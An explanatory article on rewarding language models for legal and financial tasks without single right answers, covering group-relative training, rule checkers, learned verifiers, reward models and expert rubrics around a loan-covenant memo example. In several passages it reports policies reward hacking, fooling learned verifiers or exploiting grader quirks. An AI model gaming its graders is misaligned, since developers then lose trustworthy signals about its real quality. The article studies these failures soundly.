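# Training and grading AI on legal and financial work that has no single right answer

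## What makes a legal or financial task only partly checkable?

Developers train large language models partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This has worked very well, with little human labour, when a computer program can do the scoring, as with a mathematics problem that has one numerical answer. Much legal and financial work fits the method badly. A program can check the sums in a credit memo or whether a quoted clause appears in the contract, but it cannot check whether the advice is good, and two competent professionals may well advise differently. Such work is semi-verifiable, meaning that some parts of an answer are right or wrong and others need judgement.

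### How training by reward works

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and the number that training tries to raise the "reward". *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the approach for checkable tasks its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In that paper, the policy receives a fixed positive reward if a program confirms its answer, and zero otherwise.

A bare reward is hard to interpret, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. One widely used remedy is to compare answers to the same question with each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this route in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, first appeared in the company's earlier DeepSeekMath work. The policy writes a group of G answers to one question, a grader gives each a reward r, and the training program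 turns each reward into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the wording of the best answer more probable and that of the worst less probable, while the two middle advantages have no effect. The method also limits how much the policy gains from a large change in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

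DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, with rule-based rewards alone, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

Only differences in reward within the group count. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that if all the answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of those differences. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 are nearly tied, yet they produce almost exactly the same advantages as the four above. A mathematics checker that returns 1 or 0 never creates such a near-tie, but a grader of legal memos easily might, and the training program would then treat a tiny difference in score as a real difference in quality.

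A rule-based checker is a program that grades work by fixed rules, such as matching a reference number or running test cases on code. A learned verifier is a language model, prompted or specially trained, whose scores serve as the reward. For its R1 model, DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade mathematics, code and logic, and trained reward models for general requests. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still used group-relative training for its specialist models, and the model being trained also acted as the grader on hard-to-verify tasks.

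Any grader can credit a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). *VeriFin* (2026), which presents a system for checking financial claims, reports these errors as false accepts and false rejects. Rigid rules tend to produce false negatives even in mathematics. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question whose reference answer is "for every real x, x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0". A program needs special parsing to recognise an equivalent answer in another form, and it often fails. When the researchers let a language model re-examine the answers their algebra program rejected, measured accuracy rose by about 25 percent. Some of that gain may be false positives from the language model, which they call imperfect, but they judged that it reasonably reduced false negatives.

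### A loan memo

Suppose a company has a loan agreement under which its debt may not exceed 4.0 times its yearly earnings. A breach can give the lenders the right to demand repayment, so the company wants a memo on whether it complies and what to do. Its debt is $420 million and its earnings are $100 million, so the ratio is 4.2, a breach. But the company argues that the agreement allows it to add back $10 million of costs that it regards as one-off. That would raise earnings to $110 million and lower the ratio to 3.82, which complies. The company needs earnings of only $105 million to comply, so it has to win the argument on just half of the disputed costs.

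Loan agreements commonly measure earnings by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). According to *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026), a guide to loan terms by the law firm Sidley, the calculation starts from net income, which accounting standards define, and adds those four items back. Most private credit agreements then allow further adjustments, and lenders and borrowers bargain hard over some of them.

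A program can check much of the memo. It can redo the division, look up 420 and 100 in the accounts, and compare the quoted clause with the agreement word for word. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a system that does much of this for questions about financial text and tables. The system checks whether the source supports each number, whether the numbers are comparable, and whether the calculation gives the reported result under the correct financial definition.

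That last check is difficult because company filings do not always state how to calculate a derived figure. *VeriFin* therefore compiles a registry of 59 metrics and 126 financial concepts, drawing on accounting standards and professional materials. A registry works for standard ratios, but the definition in the loan memo comes from the two sides' own contract, and they dispute what it means. Checking by program is also not entirely separate from checking by model, since *FinVerify* relies on a language model for some of its steps.

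A lawyer has to use judgement to decide which reading of "earnings" is better and how to advise a client while the point is in doubt. A cautious lawyer might tell the company to assume a breach and ask the lenders for a waiver now. A bolder one might recommend reporting 3.82, setting out the reasoning and keeping the evidence on file. Both recommendations are defensible, but the need for judgement doesn't make all answers equally good. A memo that declares "no breach" without mentioning the disputed 10 million would not be defensible.

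### Four reasons why there may be no single answer

**Several conclusions may be defensible.** Courts can read the same loan clause in opposite ways. When the mattress maker Serta Simmons Bedding restructured its debt with some of its lenders, the excluded lenders sued, and the dispute depended largely on whether the deal was an "open market purchase". The first judge found the phrase clear and sided with the participating lenders, according to ION Analytics, a financial news and data firm. An appeals court disagreed. In 2026 the bankruptcy court, building on the appeals court's view, held that the deal had breached the lenders' right to share payments proportionally, as the law firm Proskauer explains. Anyone who had used the first ruling as an answer key would have trained a model to reject the reading that eventually won. A memo written before the appeal could have argued carefully for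 either reading, though this does not make them equally strong, since the courts did eventually choose between them.

**The question may rest on unstated assumptions.** *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), in which the company Paper Instruments describes training a model for office work, gives the example of a user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies without saying how to rank them. The user may have meant by revenue, but market value, enterprise value and profit are also reasonable measures. A reward built around what this one user had in mind would penalise good answers that ranked the companies differently.

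Clarifying the question solves the problem here, but it would do little for a real dispute about a contract. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the target answer that the prompt resolves. Majumdar splits the shortfall from 1 into a resolvable gap, which more context would close, and a subjective gap, which nothing closes because the missing information has no fixed value. The top-ten question has a resolvable gap, which one added phrase closes. So does a loan question that leaves out whether to subtract the borrower's cash from its debt, a point that Sidley lists among those the parties negotiate. The disputed earnings clause doesn't fit neatly into either category. No document available today contains the answer, but it isn't simply a matter of taste, because a court may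 one day rule on it.

**Quality may be spread over many requirements.** *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) describes tasks in which an answer can meet some of the prompt's requirements and miss others. A good loan memo gives both ratios, quotes the right clause, explains what would decide the dispute and recommends a next step. One draft might do all the analysis but forget the recommendation, while another might have an excellent recommendation but round 3.82 to 3.9. Two reviewers could agree on all of this and still disagree about which draft is better, because they weigh the requirements differently. Developers often write the requirements as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, which at least forces someone to choose the weights in advance.

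**The outcome may come late or depend on luck.** This makes it hard to reward work by how it turns out instead of by opinion. A training run can't wait years to grade a memo, and the Serta litigation shows how long the wait can be. Aycock (2026), in *$400M Serta Ruling Offers Warning On Uptier Deal Risks*, puts the cost at roughly $400 million, made up of a $261 million judgment and six years of interest at 9 percent.

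Market results arrive faster, but an investment's return is a poor measure of the reasoning behind it, because a careless recommendation can make more money than a careful one. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), who developed Trade-R1, a method for training models on financial decisions, describe market rewards as verifiable but inherently noisy. They say that standard reinforcement learning on such rewards degenerates into reward hacking, where the model collects reward without doing what its developers wanted. Anyone can look up the return, but it doesn't show how much credit the recommendation deserves.

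### Different uses of "semi-verifiable"

The term "semi-verifiable" has no settled definition. Tang and colleagues apply it to Numina, a collection of mathematics questions, and use it to describe a dataset that mixes questions a program can check with questions it cannot. They call a question unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can confirm its answer. They estimated that their automatic scorer could not verify at least 40 percent of the roughly 22,000 examples in their training set.

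*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same term for whole domains of open-ended questions, such as philosophy and poetry, which have standards that are hard to turn into a test. Paper Instruments calls most professional work, including legal and financial work, non-verifiable. The loan memo is closest to what Dash and colleagues call "partially verifiable", because a single answer has both checkable and uncheckable parts.

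A task's category affects whether a model gets to practise it. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier that separates financial questions with compact, objectively checkable outcomes from those that call for open-ended analysis. It argues that a precise reward on a narrower set of tasks is better than a noisy reward that can favour similar style over correctness. That preference is reasonable, but the loan memo would presumably be classed as open-ended, and the model would then not practise the division in it, even though that step is perfectly checkable.

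### Which conditions for easy checking does the memo fail?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei's evidence for this rule of thumb is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular, so the solved ones are not a fair sample of all tasks. The essay lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score closely tracks quality, and many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank.

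The ratio in the loan memo meets the first four with no difficulty, once the task fixes which earnings figure to use. It does less well on ranking, because a quotient is either right or wrong. (Wei's answer is to average over many examples.)

The advice fails on agreement, since competent lawyers differ over the 10 million. It also fails on noise, because a reviewer's score reflects the reviewer's appetite for risk as well as the quality of the memo. If human experts do the grading, it fails on speed and scale as well, because someone has to read the agreement and the memo, then repeat the work for every other answer in the group. This is not feasible at DeepSeek's setting of 512 answers per training step. Wei remarks that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and the same is largely true of a memo full of citations. The advice may do better than the ratio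 on ranking, since reviewers can place memos on a scale from poor to excellent, even if they do not all produce the same order.

Some of the checking work can be done before training. Wei's example is an answer key, which makes any proposed solution to a competition problem trivial to check. For the memo, an expert could record both ratios, the 105 million threshold and the number of the relevant clause, and those parts of every answer would then take almost no effort to check. The advice would still have to be read and assessed. A learned verifier can do this in seconds and on many memos at once, which removes the problems of speed and scale, but the disagreement among lawyers remains and the verifier adds errors of its own.

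## Why do AI labs train with learned verifiers?

A learned verifier makes mistakes, so a lab would probably train on the loan memo without one if it could. To produce a reward some other way, the lab could write better rules, pay experts to grade every answer, train a model to predict which answers people prefer, or measure the probability the policy assigns to an expert's answer. Each of these methods has a different problem on the memo.

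### Fixed rules and unexpected wording

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong open-weight model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which answers were correct, and its judgements matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly. About 99 percent or more of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. Average recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, ranged from 0.86 for the weakest checker to 0.93 for the best, so between 7 and 14 percent of correct answers would have received no reward.

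One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Such mismatches become much more common outside mathematics. On a general science dataset that also covers some finance, the three checkers had recall of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so even the best rejected about four correct answers in ten. Huang and colleagues found that recall fell as the models writing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to match.

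A rule for grading the loan memo might look for the ratio 4.2. But a memo could say instead that the company is $20 million over its debt limit, or that its earnings are $5 million short. Both statements are correct and equivalent to a ratio of 4.2 against a limit of 4.0, but neither contains the number 4.2. A developer can add a rule for each of these statements, but will need another whenever a memo expresses the result in a new way. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, point out that valid answers in general domains vary so much in form and meaning that it is hard to write a complete set of rules.

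A rule-based checker can also pass a bad memo. Mathematics checkers mostly avoid such false positives because they examine a single final answer, but a good memo mentions both 4.2 and 3.82. A rule that searches for "4.2" will find it whether the memo treats that figure as a serious risk or dismisses it in a footnote.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that only 60.3 percent of the mathematics problems in its collection of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. For questions from many subjects, the figure was 45.4 percent. As training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, a policy trained with rule-based rewards fell from 26.2 to 16.9 percent accuracy on the multi-subject questions, while one trained with a learned verifier improved from 30.8 to 35.0 percent. The rule was crude, giving credit if the reference text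 appeared in the answer, so a more careful rule might have done better.

### What expert grading would cost

Lawyers would have no difficulty with unusual wording. The obstacle is the number of answers. As an illustration, take the size of one run by Huang and colleagues, which had 1,024 questions per training step, 8 answers to each question and 700 steps. Suppose that every answer was a loan memo and that a lawyer needed 20 minutes to grade it:

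$$1{,}024 \times 8 \times 700 \approx 5.7 \text{ million memos}, \qquad 5.7 \text{ million} \times 20 \text{ minutes} \approx 1.9 \text{ million hours}$$

At 20 minutes a memo and 2,000 working hours a year, this would take one lawyer about 960 years. At $200 an hour, it would cost about $380 million. The 20 minutes and the $200 are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, since the work would take 96 years even at two minutes a memo.

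Having lawyers grade every answer is less impractical for smaller runs. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their largest model for about 3,000 steps, with 16 questions per step and 8 answers to each question. On the same assumptions, grading those 384,000 answers would take 64 years of a lawyer's time and cost about $26 million. A rich lab could pay that once, but hardly every time it changed a setting and started over.

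Expert grading would also delay training, because the policy needs its rewards before it can go on to the next step. Grading one step of the larger run would take 100 lawyers, working eight hours a day, more than three days. Huang and colleagues' computers completed an entire run in about three days.

### Predicting what people prefer

A preference reward model makes a limited number of human judgements go further. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a model to give each answer a score, adjusting it until the differences between scores predict the choices people made. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, given scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, is

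$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If one memo scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that a reviewer will prefer it 73 percent of the time. Once trained, the model can score millions of new memos without further human help, and those scores serve as the reward.

A learned score hides the reasons behind people's preferences. A lawyer might have picked a memo because its arithmetic was right, because it quoted the correct clause, or because it read better, but the comparison records only the choice. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best way to combine such considerations varies from task to task, and that leaving the combination to a learned score often leads to reward hacking. The score is also limited by the comparisons used to train it. As training moves the policy toward kinds of answers that nobody compared, the score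 can stop tracking what people want.

The score also hides disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of lawyers prefer the memo that recommends asking for a waiver, and 40 percent prefer the one that recommends reporting 3.82. The formula fits this by scoring the waiver memo about 0.4 points higher. That gap accurately summarises legal opinion, but a policy trained to raise its score will learn to recommend the waiver practically every time, because the waiver always scores higher.

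Wu and colleagues' experiments give a small example of how a single score can miss factual errors. They trained models to write short biographies and counted the right and wrong facts. After training against a reward model called ArmoRM, a 4-billion-parameter model writing four-sentence biographies stated more correct facts (14.5 on average, up from 10.1) but also more wrong ones (8.7, up from 6.4). On the same task, an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong facts rose from 5.5 to 6.9 and its correct ones barely changed. In eight-sentence biographies, wrong facts fell in both models. The reward model was therefore of some use, but a high score did not reliably mean that the facts were right, which is a serious defect when grading a memo that contains a covenant ratio.

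### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some researchers have tried to do without a verifier. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next, so after the policy writes out its reasoning, a program can compute the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer. Good reasoning should raise that probability.

In VeriFree, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, the policy first reasons about the question. The training program then discards whatever answer the policy gave, puts the reference answer in its place, and takes the probability of that answer as the reward. With x for the question, z for the reasoning and y* for the reference answer:

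$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

VeriFree scores a piece of reasoning by the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after it. If exactly one string of text counts as correct, this probability is the policy's chance of being right after that reasoning. Suppose the chance is 30 percent. Ordinary training would sample an answer from the policy and score it 1 or 0, which averages 0.3 over many attempts. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, so the average is the same with less random variation. The update makes the better pieces of reasoning more likely. It also trains the policy directly to produce the reference answer, with more weight where the reasoning supports it.

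An 8-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree improved from 31.4 to 37.3 percent on the law questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The same model reached 35.4 percent when trained with a learned verifier instead. On the business questions, both methods raised the score from 65.9 to 74.1 percent. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how well a model would advise a client.

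*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward by averaging the probabilities of the individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, instead of multiplying them. Multiplying makes the reward very sensitive to a single unlikely synonym. In the paper's example, the token probabilities of one answer are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and those of another are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five, but the averages are almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets when the policy does no reasoning, so an answer that was easy to guess gets little reward. On seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.6, a small lead over rule-based rewards (52.6) and a learned verifier (52.0), and a larger one over the researchers' own reproduction of VeriFree (49.4).

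JEPO, the method Tang and colleagues developed, is meant for long answers such as mathematical proofs. Its aim is to make the reference answer more probable, averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. The logarithm of that average is difficult to optimise from samples, so JEPO works on a quantity that can never exceed it:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

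In effect, the reward for a piece of reasoning is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the reference answer after that reasoning. A second version averages this probability over several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm, which brings the two sides of Jensen's inequality closer together. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matched training with verifiable rewards on mathematics and did better on data that rules could check only in part or not at all. Some of their evidence is the probability the trained model gives to reference proofs, which JEPO trains it to raise.

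Zhou and colleagues, however, write that JEPO consistently performs worse than training with a verifier. They suspect one cause is that JEPO trains the policy toward the reference answer with full weight even when the reasoning is bad. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the policy still learns to write "6" after that reasoning.

All of these methods still need a reference answer, although they no longer compare two answers. For the loan memo, a lawyer would have to write a reference memo that picks one recommendation. If it recommends a waiver, even sound reasoning toward reporting 3.82 makes the reference text less probable and earns a lower reward. Zhou and colleagues say that a single reference is still a useful signal when several answers are valid, but they trained on answers of fewer than seven tokens, where the alternatives are equivalent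 forms like 8/5 and 1.6.

Rewarding a policy by the probability it assigns to a reference answer works poorly when the answer is long. If a reference memo has 500 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.8, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is useless as a reward. Averaging the probabilities solves that, but then the "not" in "the company is not in breach" counts for one five-hundredth of the reward. The reference also replaces the policy's own answer before scoring, so the memo that the policy wrote has no effect on its reward. That hardly matters when the answer is "6" and the difficulty is all in the reasoning, but it matters for a memo because the written document is what training is meant to improve.

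### Kinds of learned verifier

A learned verifier reads the policy's answer and can recognise a correct statement in wording that nobody wrote a rule for. Learned verifiers differ in what they compare the answer with.

In the simplest design, the verifier receives the question, the last step of the policy's answer and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers match. Su and colleagues used this design with a yes-or-no reward, and also tried using the verifier's probability of "yes" as the reward. If that probability is 0.7, the reward is 0.7, so this "soft" score gives partial credit when the verifier is uncertain.

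The researchers first used a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the verifier. To get a verifier that needed less compute, they saved 160,000 of its verdicts from training runs and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. The judged answers came from a policy that was still improving, so the small verifier learned from both good and bad answers, including badly formatted ones. The training questions came from Chinese university-level exams in at least 48 subjects, with law and economics among the most common. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options so the policy had to answer in its own words. The table shows percent accuracy with one of the three training algorithms they tried.

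| Reward used in training | Science and engineering | Social sciences | Humanities | Applied sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 16.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Fixed rule, yes or no | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B verifier, yes or no | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| 7B verifier, soft score | 32.7 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 28.6 | 27.4 | 31.2 |

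The learned verifier beat the rule in every field, and the small verifier did about as well as the large one that taught it. The evidence for an advantage from soft scores is weaker. With another of the algorithms, soft and yes-or-no rewards from the small verifier gave nearly the same results, at 29.0 and 29.1 percent. The results may also be inflated, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both taught the small verifier and graded the final test, so a policy that had learned its quirks would look better than it was. The researchers checked its grading against GPT-4o's and found very high agreement, though two language models can make the same mistakes. The later conference version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that strong models agree closely with human evaluators when they have a reference answer.

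This kind of verifier would accept "$20 million over its debt limit" in place of 4.2, which fixes the worst failing of the rules. It would not help grade the recommendation, because Su and colleagues instruct the verifier to answer no unless the two answers match exactly, and a memo that recommends reporting 3.82 does not match one that recommends a waiver.

With a rubric, a verifier can give credit to two memos that make different recommendations. Both can meet a criterion such as "recommends a next step and explains the risk of taking it." Whoever writes the rubric has to decide what any good recommendation must contain, but doesn't have to decide in advance which recommendation is right.

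Checking every requirement takes a lot of work, and for some tasks nobody can list them all. In RLAC, Wu and colleagues instead train a second model, a critic, to find the one thing most likely to be wrong. If an answer is correct only when it meets every criterion, checking its weakest point is as good as checking everything. The policy, which is the model being trained to do the task, writes several answers, and for each one the critic proposes a criterion it predicts the answer will fail, such as a particular date in a biography. An outside validator checks only that point. The critic earns the reward if the date is wrong, and the policy earns it otherwise. Both models improve, so the policy has to fix its errors as the critic gets better at finding them.

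When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9 percent of its facts were correct according to Wikipedia. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks, while ArmoRM reached 72.3 percent. The test was small, with biographies of 120 people for training and 50 for evaluation, but the researchers also got the best average scores on programming tasks while using 9 percent of the training data.

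RLAC needs a validator that can settle the point the critic raises. For the loan memo, a critic might say that the quoted clause is not in the agreement, which a program could check. But if the critic says that the advice is too bold, a person or a model has to judge, and that brings back the original problem. RLAC also requires an answer to meet every criterion, which is harsh for a memo because sound advice with one rounding error would fail.

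### What labs have said about their own graders

OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI used learned graders to train a product on open-ended work. The product browses the web and writes reports. Its training tasks ranged from ones with known answers, which a program could grade, to more open-ended ones with rubrics. For both kinds, a model that reasons step by step graded the responses against the known answer or the rubric. The passage on this training does not say who wrote the rubrics, how many there were, or how often the grader agreed with an expert, so readers can't judge from it how good the reward was.

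DeepSeek described a different arrangement a little earlier, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by putting several of its own judgements to a vote. Voting among six judgements raised its average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, from 87.0 to 89.6.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains how a business can train one of OpenAI's models with graders the business designs. In the guide's example, which is close to compliance work, the model uses a policy document to answer security questions about a fictional company. It returns a verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review" with an explanation. A program checks the verdict against a reference answer, and a language model grades the explanation from 0 to 1. That grader receives the whole policy document, a sample explanation,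 a description of each score level and some graded examples. For instance, an answer that is right but leaves out the compliance reports gets 0.75.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guidance says that the method requires expert graders to agree on the ideal output. It also suggests checking whether careful experts with the same information arrive at the same answers. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous and may need reframing. The recommendation in the loan memo fails this test. The task could instead ask for the facts that would decide whether the $10 million counts as earnings, since a cautious lawyer and a bold one might well list the same facts. That is a sensible exercise, but it leaves out the recommendation, which the client also wants.

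OpenAI's own training was evidently less restricted than this advice suggests, since it included open-ended tasks with rubrics. The advice and the training don't necessarily conflict, because experts who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on a rubric. OpenAI is now ending its fine-tuning service for customers. It has closed the platform to new users and is withdrawing the graders, so the guides are best read as a record of how one lab approached the problem.

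### The case for using programs wherever they work

Even so, a learned verifier need not grade the whole memo. Dash and colleagues argue for deterministic checks because they are reliable and the policy cannot directly manipulate them. A program that divides 420 by 100 gets 4.2 every time, however the memo is worded. Learned verifiers don't offer the same assurance. Huang and colleagues trained one that did better than its predecessor on a test set, but the policy still found ways to fool it.

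A developer can also make more of the answer checkable by changing its format. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends precise measures, such as numerical accuracy, for tasks that extract legal citations or financial metrics into a fixed form. The loan memo could begin with a short form that gives the ratio with and without the disputed $10 million, and the clause number. The policy then can't write 4.2 as "$20 million over", which removes most of the false negatives caused by wording. Fixed rules do badly on free text, but a form like this makes the case for them stronger than the recall figures suggest.

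When answers must be free-form text, a rule-based program can grade them first and a language model can recheck the ones it rejects. Huang and colleagues tested this hybrid with a small language model, which had no say over correct answers in standard form because the rules had already accepted them. The model trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. On general science, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they have both high precision and high recall, and a hybrid elsewhere.

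The other way to mix them is to have each grade a different part of the answer. In OpenAI's compliance example, the program checks the verdict and the model grades the explanation, and each counts for half. OpenAI's *Graders* guide points out that with equal weights in a similar case, an answer that fails the exact check scores between 0 and 0.5, and one that passes scores between 0.5 and 1. So a memo with the wrong ratio can never beat one with the right ratio, however good its advice. If the check counted for only 0.3, a memo with the wrong ratio and perfect advice would score 0.7, beating one with the right ratio and middling advice (0.5), which would score 0.65.

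With group-relative rewards, equal weights stop limiting the damage a bad learned verifier can do once the policy gets the ratio right in every memo. Fooling the verifier still gains at most half a point, but the program adds the same 0.5 to every memo, and only rescaled differences within the group count. The learned verifier then supplies the whole training signal, at full strength despite its half weight.

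## How do experts write down what a good answer must contain?

Someone has to write the rubric's criteria before a learned verifier can use them to grade the advice in the loan memo, marking each one met or unmet.

### PRBench's 19,356 criteria

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe what they believed was the largest public set of rubrics for law and finance. Their company, Scale AI, recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in all. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, the CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. The professionals based the tasks on questions that they or their clients would really ask.

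Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria. For each criterion, the expert chooses one of six levels of importance, then a whole-number weight within that level's range. Criteria weighted 8 to 10 are essential to an adequate answer, those weighted 4 to 7 add real depth or accuracy, and those weighted 1 to 3 are optional extras. Negative weights go down to −10, which is for an error that makes the whole answer invalid.

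One legal task concerns a New Hampshire client arrested for filming a police officer from his own driveway. The rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision on filming the police, 7 for inferring that a driveway is often publicly visible, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer approach the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss.

PRBench's rules require a criterion to be correct, to cover exactly one aspect of the answer, and to be true or false in a way that most readers would agree on. It must also contain all the information a grader needs. For example, it should read "cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*" rather than "cites the leading case", which would leave the grader to work out which case that is. Together, the criteria should cover everything in a perfect answer without repeating each other, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake.

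Even the published samples don't always follow these rules. In the filming task, several criteria depend on the same point, that the officer could not expect privacy while doing his public duties, so an answer that makes this point well earns credit for it several times. A sample task on bank liquidity has a 10-point criterion that requires four separate steps, so an answer with three of them gets none of the 10 points.

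A second expert in the field reviewed and edited each task, an automated check compared the criteria with the rules, and reviewers read a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They marked "agree" 93.9 percent of the time. That figure measures whether the criteria are valid, not how often two people grading the same answer would give it the same marks, which Akyürek and colleagues tested separately. It also doesn't measure whether a rubric is complete, because the experts judged only the criteria listed.

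### From criteria to a reward

To turn the verdicts into one number, Akyürek and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divide by the sum of the positive weights. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion j, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and an answer with serious errors can score below zero.

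PRBench uses this number to test models, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar one to train them. *Rubrics as Rewards* words criteria about errors positively, as in "avoids misinformation", instead of giving errors negative weights. This changes the scores but not what a policy learns from group-relative training. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 20 points but contains an error worth 5. It scores 15/20, or 0.75, if the error has a negative weight, and 20/25, or 0.8, if avoiding the error has a positive one. The rewording shifts and rescales the rewards of all answers to that question in the same way, and the advantage formula cancels both changes.

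Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the verifier judges each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the verifier reads the whole rubric next to the answer and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The explicit method shows where an answer lost points, but someone has to choose the weights. The implicit method avoids that choice but doesn't show how the verifier balanced, for example, a wrong ratio against good advice.

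Their experiments were in medicine and science. They used OpenAI models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 questions in each field, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 16 answers to each question. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, implicit aggregation scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than training on a 1-to-10 score with no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 percent. Implicit aggregation did best overall, and the researchers found fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse because it missed what each question required. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from the trained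 model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Another experiment compared sources of rubrics. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. They used implicit aggregation for all the rubric rows in this table.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Bare score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Score for closeness to a reference answer | 31.7 |
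| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Writing the rubric without a reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points, which removed nearly all of the rubric's advantage over comparing each answer with the reference. Model-written rubrics did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, but their 1.1-point lead is too small to show that they are better.

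In another comparison, weighting the criteria by importance made little difference. A policy trained on full rubrics scored 37.2 percent, and one trained on the same rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8 percent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent, so the optional criteria evidently helped.

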